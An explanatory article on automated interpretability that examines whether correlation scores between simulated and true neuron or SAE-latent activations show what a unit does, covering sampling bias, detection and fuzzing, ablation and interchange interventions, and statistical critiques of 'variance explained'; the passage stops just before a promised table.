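# Does a high correlation score show that an explanation captures what a unit in a neural network does?

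## How an explanation of a unit gets its score

Large neural networks have too many units for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers use automated interpretability, in which one language model writes a short explanation of each unit and another tests it. The test produces a score, often the correlation between the unit's real activity and the activity that the testing model predicts from the explanation. Researchers use these scores to compare interpretability methods and to choose units for closer study or editing. They disagree about how far a score supports claims about the unit's effect on the network's output.

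### Units, activations and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network passes a long list of numbers through a series of layers and uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A neuron is a single entry in one of these lists, and its activation is the value of that entry at a given token. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the wider term "unit" for any function that turns the network's input into one number. Neurons are units, and so are directions in activation space, which are weighted sums of neurons. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, are not units because their output is a whole list of numbers. Researchers say that a unit fires when its activation rises clearly above its resting value, which is usually zero.

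Many neurons fire in contexts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and no short description fits such a neuron well. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around the problem. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce the activations of one layer of the language model. Its encoder turns the layer's list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

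$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $b$ a fixed offset. Each $f_i$ and its direction form one latent, whose activation is $f_i(x)$. (Most papers call latents "features".) Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and keeps the number of active latents small. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with autoencoders in which fewer than 60 latents were active at a time, out of 131,000 in one case. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a single concept. But an SAE can have millions of latents, far more than people could describe by hand.

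### Explain, simulate, correlate

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and, according to OpenAI's short summary of the same title, 307,200 neurons.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how Bills and colleagues generated explanations. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. They gave these texts to GPT-4, the explainer, with the neuron's activation next to each token, and GPT-4 returned a short phrase, such as "Years, specifically four-digit years", which Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later examined in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Explanations were worse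 when the explainer received random texts instead of strongly activating ones.

A fresh copy of GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It receives the explanation and a new set of texts, this time without activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. It assigns a probability to each number, and the prediction is the average of the numbers weighted by those probabilities. If the simulator gives 0 a probability of 10%, 1 a probability of 70% and 2 a probability of 20%, the simulated activation is 1.1.

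The last step compares the simulated activations with the true ones. Write $a_i$ for the true activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ for the simulated one, with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_s$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ over all $n$ tokens in the scoring texts. The correlation score is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(s_i-\mu_s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

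The correlation score equals 1 when the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. The calculation pools the tokens from all scoring texts, which gives a different result from averaging each text's correlation.

Most neurons' explanations scored low. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covers most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total.

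### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves over

Researchers often translate a correlation into a share of variance explained, $R^2$. The definition compares the simulator's mean squared error with the variance of the true activations:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(a_i-s_i)^2}{\sigma_a^2}$$

A perfect simulator has an $R^2$ of 1. One that always predicts the mean activation has an $R^2$ of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative value. It is common to read $R^2$ off as the square of $r$, but the two agree only under a condition. Expanding the squared error gives

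$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-s_i)^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2r\,\sigma_a\sigma_s + (\mu_s-\mu_a)^2$$

Now let $k=\sigma_s/\sigma_a$ be the spread of the predictions relative to the spread of the true activations, and let $d=(\mu_s-\mu_a)/\sigma_a$ be the error in their mean, in the same units. Dividing by $\sigma_a^2$ and collecting terms yields

$$R^2 = 2rk - k^2 - d^2 = r^2 - (k-r)^2 - d^2$$

The two subtracted squares penalize predictions for having the wrong scale and the wrong mean. Both are zero when $d=0$ and $k=r$, which is the case after fitting the best straight line from the simulated activations to the true ones. So $r^2$ is the highest $R^2$ that rescaling and shifting the predictions can reach. When $r=0.8$, that maximum is 0.64, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. With the same $r$ and the right mean, $R^2$ is 0.60 if the predictions have the same spread as the true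 activations ($k=1$). If they have twice the spread ($k=2$), $R^2$ is $-0.8$, which is worse than guessing the mean activation at every token.

Correlation suits the simulator because it ignores scale, and the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 has no fixed relation to the neuron's own range. Scale does matter when an experimenter feeds simulated activations back into the network. Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) scores descriptions of neurons in vision models both by correlation and by feeding simulated activations back, and it adds two scaling parameters only for the second method.

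### Which texts enter the score

Both $r$ and $R^2$ depend on the texts over which the researcher computes them. A random sample from a large corpus gives an estimate of how well the explanation does on ordinary input. But most units fire rarely. An SAE latent that fires on one text in 1,000 has a 98% chance of not firing on any of 20 random texts. The true activations are then all zero, so $\sigma_a$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. A usable estimate would take thousands of texts per latent, and simulating activations on that many takes a lot of compute.

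Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes texts that activate the unit most with texts drawn at random. According to Huang and colleagues, the published scores are based on ten texts per neuron, five of each kind. Paulo and colleagues describe the mixture as standard in the literature and as a way to reduce variance with little computation, but they acknowledge that it introduces bias. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason to use it. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation over its whole range, but its strongest activations at least show whether the method works where a simple explanation could exist.

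The bias favours explanations that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI uses the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", with an explanation that mentions just the word "stop". Suppose, for illustration, that the latent fires on one text in 1,000, that "stop" occurs in four texts in 1,000, and that each text counts simply as firing or not firing. If $p$ is the share of texts on which the latent fires and $q$ the larger share on which the explanation predicts that it will, the correlation works out as

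$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

On random texts this gives 0.50, a fair penalty for an explanation that is wrong three times out of four when it predicts firing. When half of the texts are top-activating, $p$ and $q$ both rise to about one half and $r$ becomes 0.997. With only five top-activating and five random texts, about 98% of samples would contain no counterexample and give a score of 1.

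Oikarinen and colleagues measured the same effect on real units in vision and language models. They took the best-fitting concept for each unit, added its label to random inputs until twice as many carried it, and checked whether the correlation fell. It fell for 99.9% of the units when they sampled inputs uniformly, but for only 60% when they used 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs.

### Detection and fuzzing

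Simulation means predicting a number at every token, which takes long prompts and a capable model. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE latents. A latent is zero nearly all the time, so a predictor would capture most of the variance if it only distinguished "on" from "off" and guessed the average nonzero activation whenever it predicted "on". They treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier and test it with two simpler tasks.

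In detection, a judge model receives the explanation and several short texts, and answers for each text whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the texts come with some tokens marked, and the judge answers whether the marks sit on the tokens where the latent fires. For the wrong answers in fuzzing, the experimenter marks tokens at random. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts explanations of SAE latents, computes its fuzzing score from ten texts in each of ten bands of activation strength and 100 texts without activation. Its formula is

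$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $TP/P$ is the share of active cases that the judge gets right and $TN/N$ the share of inactive ones. Guessing yields 0.5. Other groups report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge rates a random active case above a random inactive one, for which guessing also yields 0.5. A fuzzing score of 0.8 is thus a different quantity from a correlation of 0.8.

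Paulo and colleagues estimated what each method costs for 100,000 latents with 100 texts per latent. They gave separate estimates for two versions of simulation, one with all tokens in a single prompt and one with a separate prompt for each token. The single-prompt version requires access to token probabilities, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer at the time.

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Cost with Llama 70B (US dollars) | Cost with Claude Sonnet 3.5 (US dollars) |
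|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 588 | 5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 676 | 6,200 |
| Simulation, single prompt | 104,900 | 3,600 | 31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 18,700 | 219,100 |

Detection and fuzzing scores agree only partly with simulation scores; EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of the other two. Fuzzing resembles simulation more closely than detection does, since fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens. An explanation that names the right tokens but misses the context they need can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both. Both tasks cover weak activations, which top-and-random sampling largely skips. But EleutherAI points out that they share another weakness with simulation, because their negative examples are random and the judge seldom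 sees a near miss such as "stop" in the wrong context.

### Scores in use in 2026

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists two systems as dominant: OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's Delphi, the software library that implements detection and fuzzing. It puts Delphi's saving at about 150-fold, which is more than the table above suggests because it includes the switch to open models. Plain correlation is also still used. *NeuronScope* (2026), which deals with polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out data. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines four public pipelines where readers are likely to meet such scores: Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, Delphi, the benchmark suite SAEBench, and the top-and-random data that OpenAI released in 2023.

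van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, call scores of this kind the dominant means of judging how interpretable SAE latents are. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing they include purity, for which a judge grades ordinary texts from 0 to 2 by how well they fit the explanation. Purity is high when the texts with the strongest activations are also the ones that fit. Some researchers skip prediction altogether. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o receives a latent's top-activating texts, writes a description and assigns a score from a fixed rubric in the same reply, and the paper reports the mean over 100 latents.

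### Four claims about what a unit does

All of these scores compare a description with the inputs on which a unit fires. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the method explains a neuron's behaviour "without saying anything about its downstream effects". In its example, a neuron that fires on periods could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The description "fires on periods" would be correct in both cases. What a neuron "does" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

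An input claim states which inputs make the unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues define the aim of such an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation, and note that most existing explanations are of this type. To test an input claim, a researcher runs the network and records activations without changing the network. The formula for $r$ contains only true and simulated activations, so the score doesn't depend on how later parts of the network use the unit's output. Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero would remove its influence on the output but leave its activations on a given text, and therefore its correlation score, unchanged.

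A unit's importance is how much the network's output depends on it. Measuring importance requires an intervention, which means setting the unit's activation while the network runs and observing what changes downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes the unit's information, for example by fixing its activation at zero or at its mean. A common measure of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. Measuring importance doesn't require a verbal explanation of the unit. Ablating the periods neuron could change those probabilities a great deal without revealing whether the neuron helps predict capital letters or count sentences.

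Bills and colleagues also devised an ablation score, which does depend on the explanation. They replaced the neuron's activations with simulated ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output, compared with replacing the activations with their mean. This takes a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation score after finding that the two scores agreed reasonably well. Mistakes in the simulation lower the ablation score only to the extent that they change the output, so the score reflects both how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations and how much those activations matter to the output. The explanation still doesn't have to describe how the output changes.

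An output claim states how the unit's firing affects the output. For the periods neuron, it might state that firing makes capitalised words more likely. Researchers usually test output claims by steering, which means raising or lowering the activation while the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in the model Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. For such latents they propose intervention scoring, which measures how much more probability a scoring model assigns to the explanation when given steered text.

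A few evaluations now score an explanation's claims about what activates a unit separately from its claims about how the unit affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues' *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) and *SAEExplainer* (2026) both do this. For *SAEExplainer*'s input score, a model writes five texts that should activate the latent and five neutral ones, and the explanation passes if the first set has the higher mean activation. For the output score, a judge sees three texts and must pick the one that the language model generated with this latent amplified. The other two were generated with random latents amplified. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

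Mediation is the most specific of the four claims. It states that the unit carries a given concept through the computation, so that later layers obtain the concept from this unit. Huang and colleagues test it with an interchange intervention, in which the unit receives, while the network processes one input, the activation that it takes on another. Suppose the explanation is "years". The base input $b$ is "The year after 2023 is", and the source input $s$ is "The year after 1998 is". Let $z$ be the activation of unit $a$ on the source, and let $M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)$ be the state of the network when it processes the base with the unit set to $z$. The claim is that for every such pair

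$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $\tau$ extracts the behaviour of interest, here the predicted year. Left alone, the network answers 2024 to the base input. If the unit carries the year, the transplanted activation should change the answer to 1999. Huang and colleagues require a task that the network already performs without error, so that a wrong answer after the transplant counts against the explanation and not against the network's arithmetic. A unit can fire on years and on nothing else and fail this test, because later layers may get the year from other units. In the terms that Huang and colleagues adopt, the unit then encodes the concept, but the network does not use it there.

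## The case for trusting the correlation score

Input claims, which describe what activates a unit, are easier to test than claims about importance, output or mediation, and most published scores test only input claims. Researchers have defended this practice with evidence that correlation scores roughly agree with ablation scores, and with experiments in which correlation separated accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones better than other metrics did. For some uses, an accurate input claim is also enough.

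### Correlation as a proxy for ablation

Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard in the work of Bills and colleagues. They define the score as

$$A = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

$m(x)$ is the unmodified network's next-token probabilities on text $x$. In the numerator, the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace those of neuron $n$. The denominator instead uses the neuron's mean activation $\mu$ at every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the tokens of the text. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the mean does.

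This calculation requires separate extra runs of the network for each neuron, whereas one ordinary run over the texts gives the true activations of all neurons. Bills and colleagues therefore relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some agreement. The divergence is zero when the replacement equals the true activation, and for small errors it grows roughly with the square of the error. Let $w_i$ be the output's sensitivity to the neuron at token $i$, and assume that the effects at different tokens add up. Then

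$$A \approx 1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-s_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-\mu_a)^2}$$

If the sensitivity is the same at every token, the weights cancel and the ablation score equals $R^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, the ablation score could then be as high as 0.64 if the experimenter first rescales the simulated activations to fit the true ones.

The correlation and ablation scores can differ when the network's output is more sensitive to the neuron on some tokens than on others. Suppose that two groups of tokens have the same mean activation, and that the first holds 80% of the variance and the second holds 20%. A simulator that predicts the activations perfectly on the first group and predicts only the mean on the second has a correlation of 0.89. If the output is equally sensitive on all tokens, the ablation score is 0.80. The ablation score drops to 0.29 if the output is ten times as sensitive on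 the second group, and rises to 0.98 if the output is a tenth as sensitive there. How well correlation substitutes for ablation therefore depends on the network and the neuron. Bills and colleagues compared the scores on a model that is small by current standards, and individual neurons could have a high correlation and a low ablation score despite the trend across its neurons.

A separate worry is that one language model could write explanations in a code that another model can use but people can't understand, and that these explanations could still score well. Bills and colleagues hired contractors to evaluate explanations, and Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the ones that scored well. OpenAI also found higher scores where one would expect better explanations, both when GPT-4 revised its explanation after looking for counterexamples and when a more capable model wrote the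 explanations. These results support the score as a measure of how well a readable description fits the activations. They don't bear on the neuron's effects, because an explanation such as "fires on periods" describes only when the neuron activates.

### Directions optimised for the score

Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, which could mean that the method is weak or that single neurons are the wrong units to explain. Bills and colleagues tried to find out which was true by searching for directions in activation space that are easier to explain. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps. First, GPT-4 explains the current direction and simulates its activations. Then the researchers adjust the direction so that its true activations correlate better with the simulated ones.

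In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Since GPT-4 wrote and simulated the explanations in both cases, its limitations cannot be the only reason for the neurons' low scores. The layer contains units that a short description fits well, and most of them are not single neurons.

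The result is weaker evidence that the network uses those units. The search selects directions by the same score it reports. Carried to completion, its second step would be a linear regression that predicts the simulated activations from the layer's activations, since regression finds the weighted sum with the highest correlation. Such a search can succeed for any concept that the layer's activations encode linearly, whether or not later layers read the concept from that direction. Finding out whether they do would require intervening on the direction.

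### Sanity checks on 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether correlation is a good measure even of an input claim. They showed that 19 published evaluation methods fit one scheme. Each method compares a list of the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a list of labels recording how far each input contains the concept named in the explanation. The labels may come from a dataset, human raters or a model, and the simulated activations of Bills and colleagues count as labels too. This common form let Oikarinen and colleagues test 18 formulas for comparing the lists.

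Their motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that contain the concept. Precision is the share of pictures containing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table below adds F1 and correlation to the example. It replaces the original's overly broad explanation, "animal", with "mammal", because all six pictures show animals and correlation is undefined for a label that never varies.

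| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mammal | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Recall gives a perfect score to "mammal" as well as "pet", and precision gives one to "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet". The other three metrics give a perfect score only to "pet".

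The two sanity checks apply the same idea to real neurons. The Missing Labels test starts with the best concept for a neuron and deletes each of its labels with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too specific. The Extra Labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too general. The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a neuron as a success if the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passed a test if it succeeded on over 90% of neurons. The metric also had to pass both tests on idealised neurons whose activations match a concept exactly.

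The table gives the results on real neurons for ten of the metrics. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts.

| Metric | Score falls, Missing Labels | Score falls, Extra Labels | Passes | Average rank, known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes | 2.3 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes | 3.9 |
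| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes | 6.7 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes | 6.7 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no | 7.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no | 7.3 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no | 11.0 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no | 10.7 |

Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting a concept as present varies. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

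Recall and precision fail because each measures only one kind of error. Most other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in 1,000 and a concept matches it perfectly. If we then wrongly label an equal number of other inputs as containing the concept, half the labels are wrong, but accuracy only falls from 1 to 0.999 because the neuron and the labels still agree on nearly all the other inputs. Balanced accuracy, the formula behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing score, falls to 0.9995. Correlation falls to 0.71, F1 to 0.67 and IoU to 0.50. The five metrics that passed are sensitive to both kinds of error and depend very little on the many inputs that neither activate the neuron nor contain the concept.

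Correlation does not pass with top-and-random sampling. It failed on real neurons, and in the Extra Labels test its score fell for only 43.6% of the idealised neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave like recall, which they say accounts for the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found for explanations with very high published scores. So the endorsement covers correlation over a representative sample of inputs, but not the 0.718 for optimised directions or other top-and-random scores.

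Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they repeated the Extra Labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions, which answers a possible objection that nobody writes explanations by adding labels at random. They also argue that common errors make an explanation either too specific or too general. An explanation is too specific if it names only one of the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to, and too general if it leaves out a necessary context.

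The experiment on known concepts used units whose correct descriptions were already known, such as the neurons in an image classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one class. It scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. Correlation had the best average rank across the models and datasets. This is good evidence that correlation picks out the right description of a unit's inputs. It is less informative about causal role, because a final-layer neuron is part of the output, so its label describes both what it detects and what it contributes. The label of a neuron in the middle of a network need not describe both.

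### Correlation over the full range of inputs

If the score is trustworthy only with representative sampling, the main obstacle is the cost of that sampling. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this cost for studies with human raters. Earlier studies mostly asked raters whether an explanation matched a neuron's top-activating images, which measures recall. Labelling all 50,000 images in a dataset for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600.

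Their solution also oversamples informative images, but it corrects for the oversampling. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, provides a rough estimate of which images contain the concept. The researchers use this estimate to sample more heavily from the images likely to contribute most to the correlation. They then weight each image by $p/q$, where $p$ is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and $q$ is its actual chance, so an image that is ten times as likely to be selected counts for a tenth as much. Top-and-random scoring has no such correction, so its bias comes from how researchers compute the score and is avoidable even when they study rare events.

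The other difficulty was rater error. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were wrong about 23% of the time, so for a rare concept their mistaken "yes" answers would far outnumber the correct ones. To reduce these errors, the researchers combined three ratings per image with a prior estimate, usually from SigLIP, of how likely the concept was to be present. Together the two techniques cut costs about 40-fold, and a study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs cost $2,160.

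*Beyond Top Activations* compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, an earlier method from the same group, came first with an average correlation of 0.21, and the other four averaged between 0.10 and 0.15. Its lead depends partly on SigLIP, which also supplied the labels that Linear Explanations learned from. When a uniform prior replaces SigLIP's estimates, the method's score on one of the classifiers falls from 0.25 to 0.10, against 0.09 for the runner-up, according to the paper's supplement. The method still ranked first under every way of combining the ratings.

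*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also reported ablation scores more than three times as high as those of existing explanations, so the method that led on correlation also led on an interventional score. This fits with what Bills and colleagues found in a language model, although agreement about which method is best gives little evidence about any particular neuron.

The best method's average score is 0.21, which also limits how many explanations can have high scores. At a correlation of 0.21, an explanation's predictions account for about 4% of the variance in a neuron's activations, even after the best rescaling.

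### When an input claim is enough

Some users of an explanation only want to know what a unit detects. Suppose a developer wants to flag texts on a certain topic and finds a unit whose explanation names that topic. The developer can flag a text when the unit's activation is high. This works equally well if later layers ignore the unit, so the developer would learn nothing useful from ablating it.

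Correlation suits this purpose because it is symmetric. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish between using a concept to predict a unit's activation and using the activation to detect the concept. Precision and recall trade places when one switches between these tasks, while the correlation is the same for both. (How often a flag is right also depends on how common the topic is in the texts that the developer screens.)

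The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports a test of this use. For each class in three image datasets, the researchers picked the neuron whose explanation best matched the class name and measured how well its activation identified images of that class. The neurons came from a network trained on a different dataset, ImageNet. The table shows the average AUC next to the average correlation from the rating study.

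| Explanation method | Correlation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The method with the highest correlation found the best detectors on all three datasets, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect on Places365 was only 0.001. The order below first place was less consistent, with INVERT beating CLIP-Dissect on CIFAR-100 but coming last on Places365. This test of four methods supports using correlation to choose between explanation methods, but it cannot show how well a detector with a given score will perform.

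Flagging also depends on the description staying accurate on new kinds of text. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those used for scoring, because the explanations describe a correlation and not the mechanism that produces the activations. A developer would need to test the flag on the kinds of text it will screen.

### What the position asserts about causal role

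People who trust the correlation score claim little about a unit's causal role. In the model that Bills and colleagues studied, replacing a neuron's true activations with simulated ones tended to disturb the output less when the neuron had a higher correlation score. That gives some reason to expect a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 to have a better ablation score than one with 0.3, but it doesn't guarantee a particular ablation score for either.

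A high ablation score also does not show that the neuron is important. The score is relative to the effect of replacing the neuron's activations with their mean, so multiplying every sensitivity $w_i$ by the same constant leaves it unchanged. A neuron with almost no influence on the output can therefore score as high as one with a large influence.

The position also leaves open what a neuron does downstream. A perfect simulation of the periods neuron would get an ablation score of 1 whichever of the two accounts of its downstream effect is correct. OpenAI presents explaining whole circuits, in which many neurons and attention heads work together, as a goal for later work.

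Oikarinen and colleagues also limit their claims to which inputs activate a neuron, and they describe passing their sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* treats the relationship between a neuron's activation and the model's output as a separate problem that will require a different method.

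## Why variance explained is not explanation

In statistics, "variance explained" means only that one set of numbers helps to predict another. Statisticians have objected to reading more into the phrase, and their objections apply to neural networks with little change.

Karl Pearson, the statistician who developed the correlation coefficient, did not intend it to measure causes. In *Pearson's Wrong Turning* (2005), Northcott writes that Pearson thought causation unscientific, called it a "fetish" in 1911, and wanted correlation to replace it. The formula therefore contains only observed data and treats both variables alike, so the correlation of X with Y is the same as that of Y with X, even though a cause and its effect can't be swapped. Northcott argues that scientists later went back to asking about causes but kept Pearson's measure.

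### One mechanism, different values of R²

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the main objection in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012). He starts from a case in which a linear model is true:

$$Y = c + bX + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ and is uncorrelated with $X$. Suppose that we know $c$ and $b$ exactly. The best prediction of $Y$ is then $c+bX$, and its mean squared error is $s^2$. Since the variance of $Y$ is $b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+s^2$,

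$$R^2 = 1-\frac{s^2}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+s^2} = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)+s^2}$$

Let $b$ and $s$ both equal 1. If $X$ has a variance of 9, $R^2$ is 0.9, and if $X$ has a variance of 1/9, $R^2$ is 0.1. $R^2$ changes only because the variance of $X$ does. The mechanism is the same in both cases, since increasing $X$ by 1 adds 1 to $Y$, and the predictions miss by the same amount on average.

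Clay Ford tested this and several of Shalizi's other claims with simulations in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* (2015). With 100 values of $X$ spread between 1 and 10, a correct model had an $R^2$ of 0.94. When Ford narrowed the range to between 1 and 2, $R^2$ fell to 0.15, but the mean squared error stayed at 0.65. A wrong model can also have a high $R^2$. Ford generated data in which $Y$ grows with the square of $X$, fitted a straight line, and got an $R^2$ of 0.85.

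Northcott gives an example in which a ball's acceleration is the sum of two causes, kick and wind. Two teams of five footballers kick with identical strength, one on a mountain pass with gusty wind and the other on a prairie with a steady breeze. The average wind is the same in both places.

| | Mountain | Prairie |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of the kick | 12 | 12 |
| Average contribution of the wind | 15 | 15 |
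| Variance of the kick | 18 | 18 |
| Variance of the wind | 50 | 2 |
| $r^2$ between kick and acceleration | 0.143 | 0.891 |
| $r^2$ between wind and acceleration | 0.691 | 0.018 |

The $r^2$ values are accurate about variance, since most of the variation on the mountain does come from the wind. But someone who took them as measures of how much kicking matters would conclude that the prairie team kicks to far greater effect, when exchanging the teams would change nothing. Northcott proposes to measure a cause by comparing the outcome with and without it while the background stays fixed, which gives 12 for the kick in both places. (Richard Lewontin had touched on the difference between explaining a level and explaining a variance in his 1974 critique of the analysis of variance.)

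### Deaths in Chicago

In these examples $X$ at least causes $Y$. Shalizi's second argument uses daily deaths in Chicago from 1987 to 2000, excluding accidents. He fitted a smooth curve to the deaths with the date as the only predictor. The squared correlation between the curve and the actual deaths was 0.35. In the usual phrase, the date "explains" 35% of the variance in deaths, although the date doesn't cause any deaths.

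Shalizi then predicted deaths from temperature, ozone, sulfur dioxide and particulates, which could plausibly affect mortality. This model had a lower $R^2$, 0.27, and its predictions reproduced most of the curve he had obtained from the date. Adding the date to the second model raised $R^2$ to 0.30. The date and the pollutants enter the formula in the same way, so we need knowledge from outside the data to tell that the pollutants are possible causes and the date is a stand-in for the seasons. Shalizi suggests describing $R^2$ as the share of variance that the predictions "retain".

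A unit's explanation can be a stand-in in the same sense. Suppose that a neuron fires on the word "Celsius" and that its explanation is "weather forecasts". If, in the scoring set, nearly every text containing that word is a forecast and nearly every forecast contains the word, the explanation will predict very well which texts activate the neuron. Yet adding "Celsius" to a recipe would make the neuron fire, and removing the word from a forecast would stop it from firing. The score would be misleading even about what activates the neuron, which is a separate question from how the neuron affects the output.

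### Units that fire rarely

The spread of $X$ has a counterpart for units, which is how often they fire. Suppose that each token counts simply as firing or not firing, and that an explanation catches 90% of a unit's firings and wrongly flags 5% of the tokens on which the unit does not fire. Write $h$ for the first rate, $f$ for the second and $p$ for the share of tokens on which the unit fires. The explanation then flags a share $q = ph+(1-p)f$ of all tokens. The covariance between flags and firings is $p(1-p)(h-f)$, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

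$$r = (h-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The table applies this formula to the same explanation, with $h=0.9$ and $f=0.05$ throughout.

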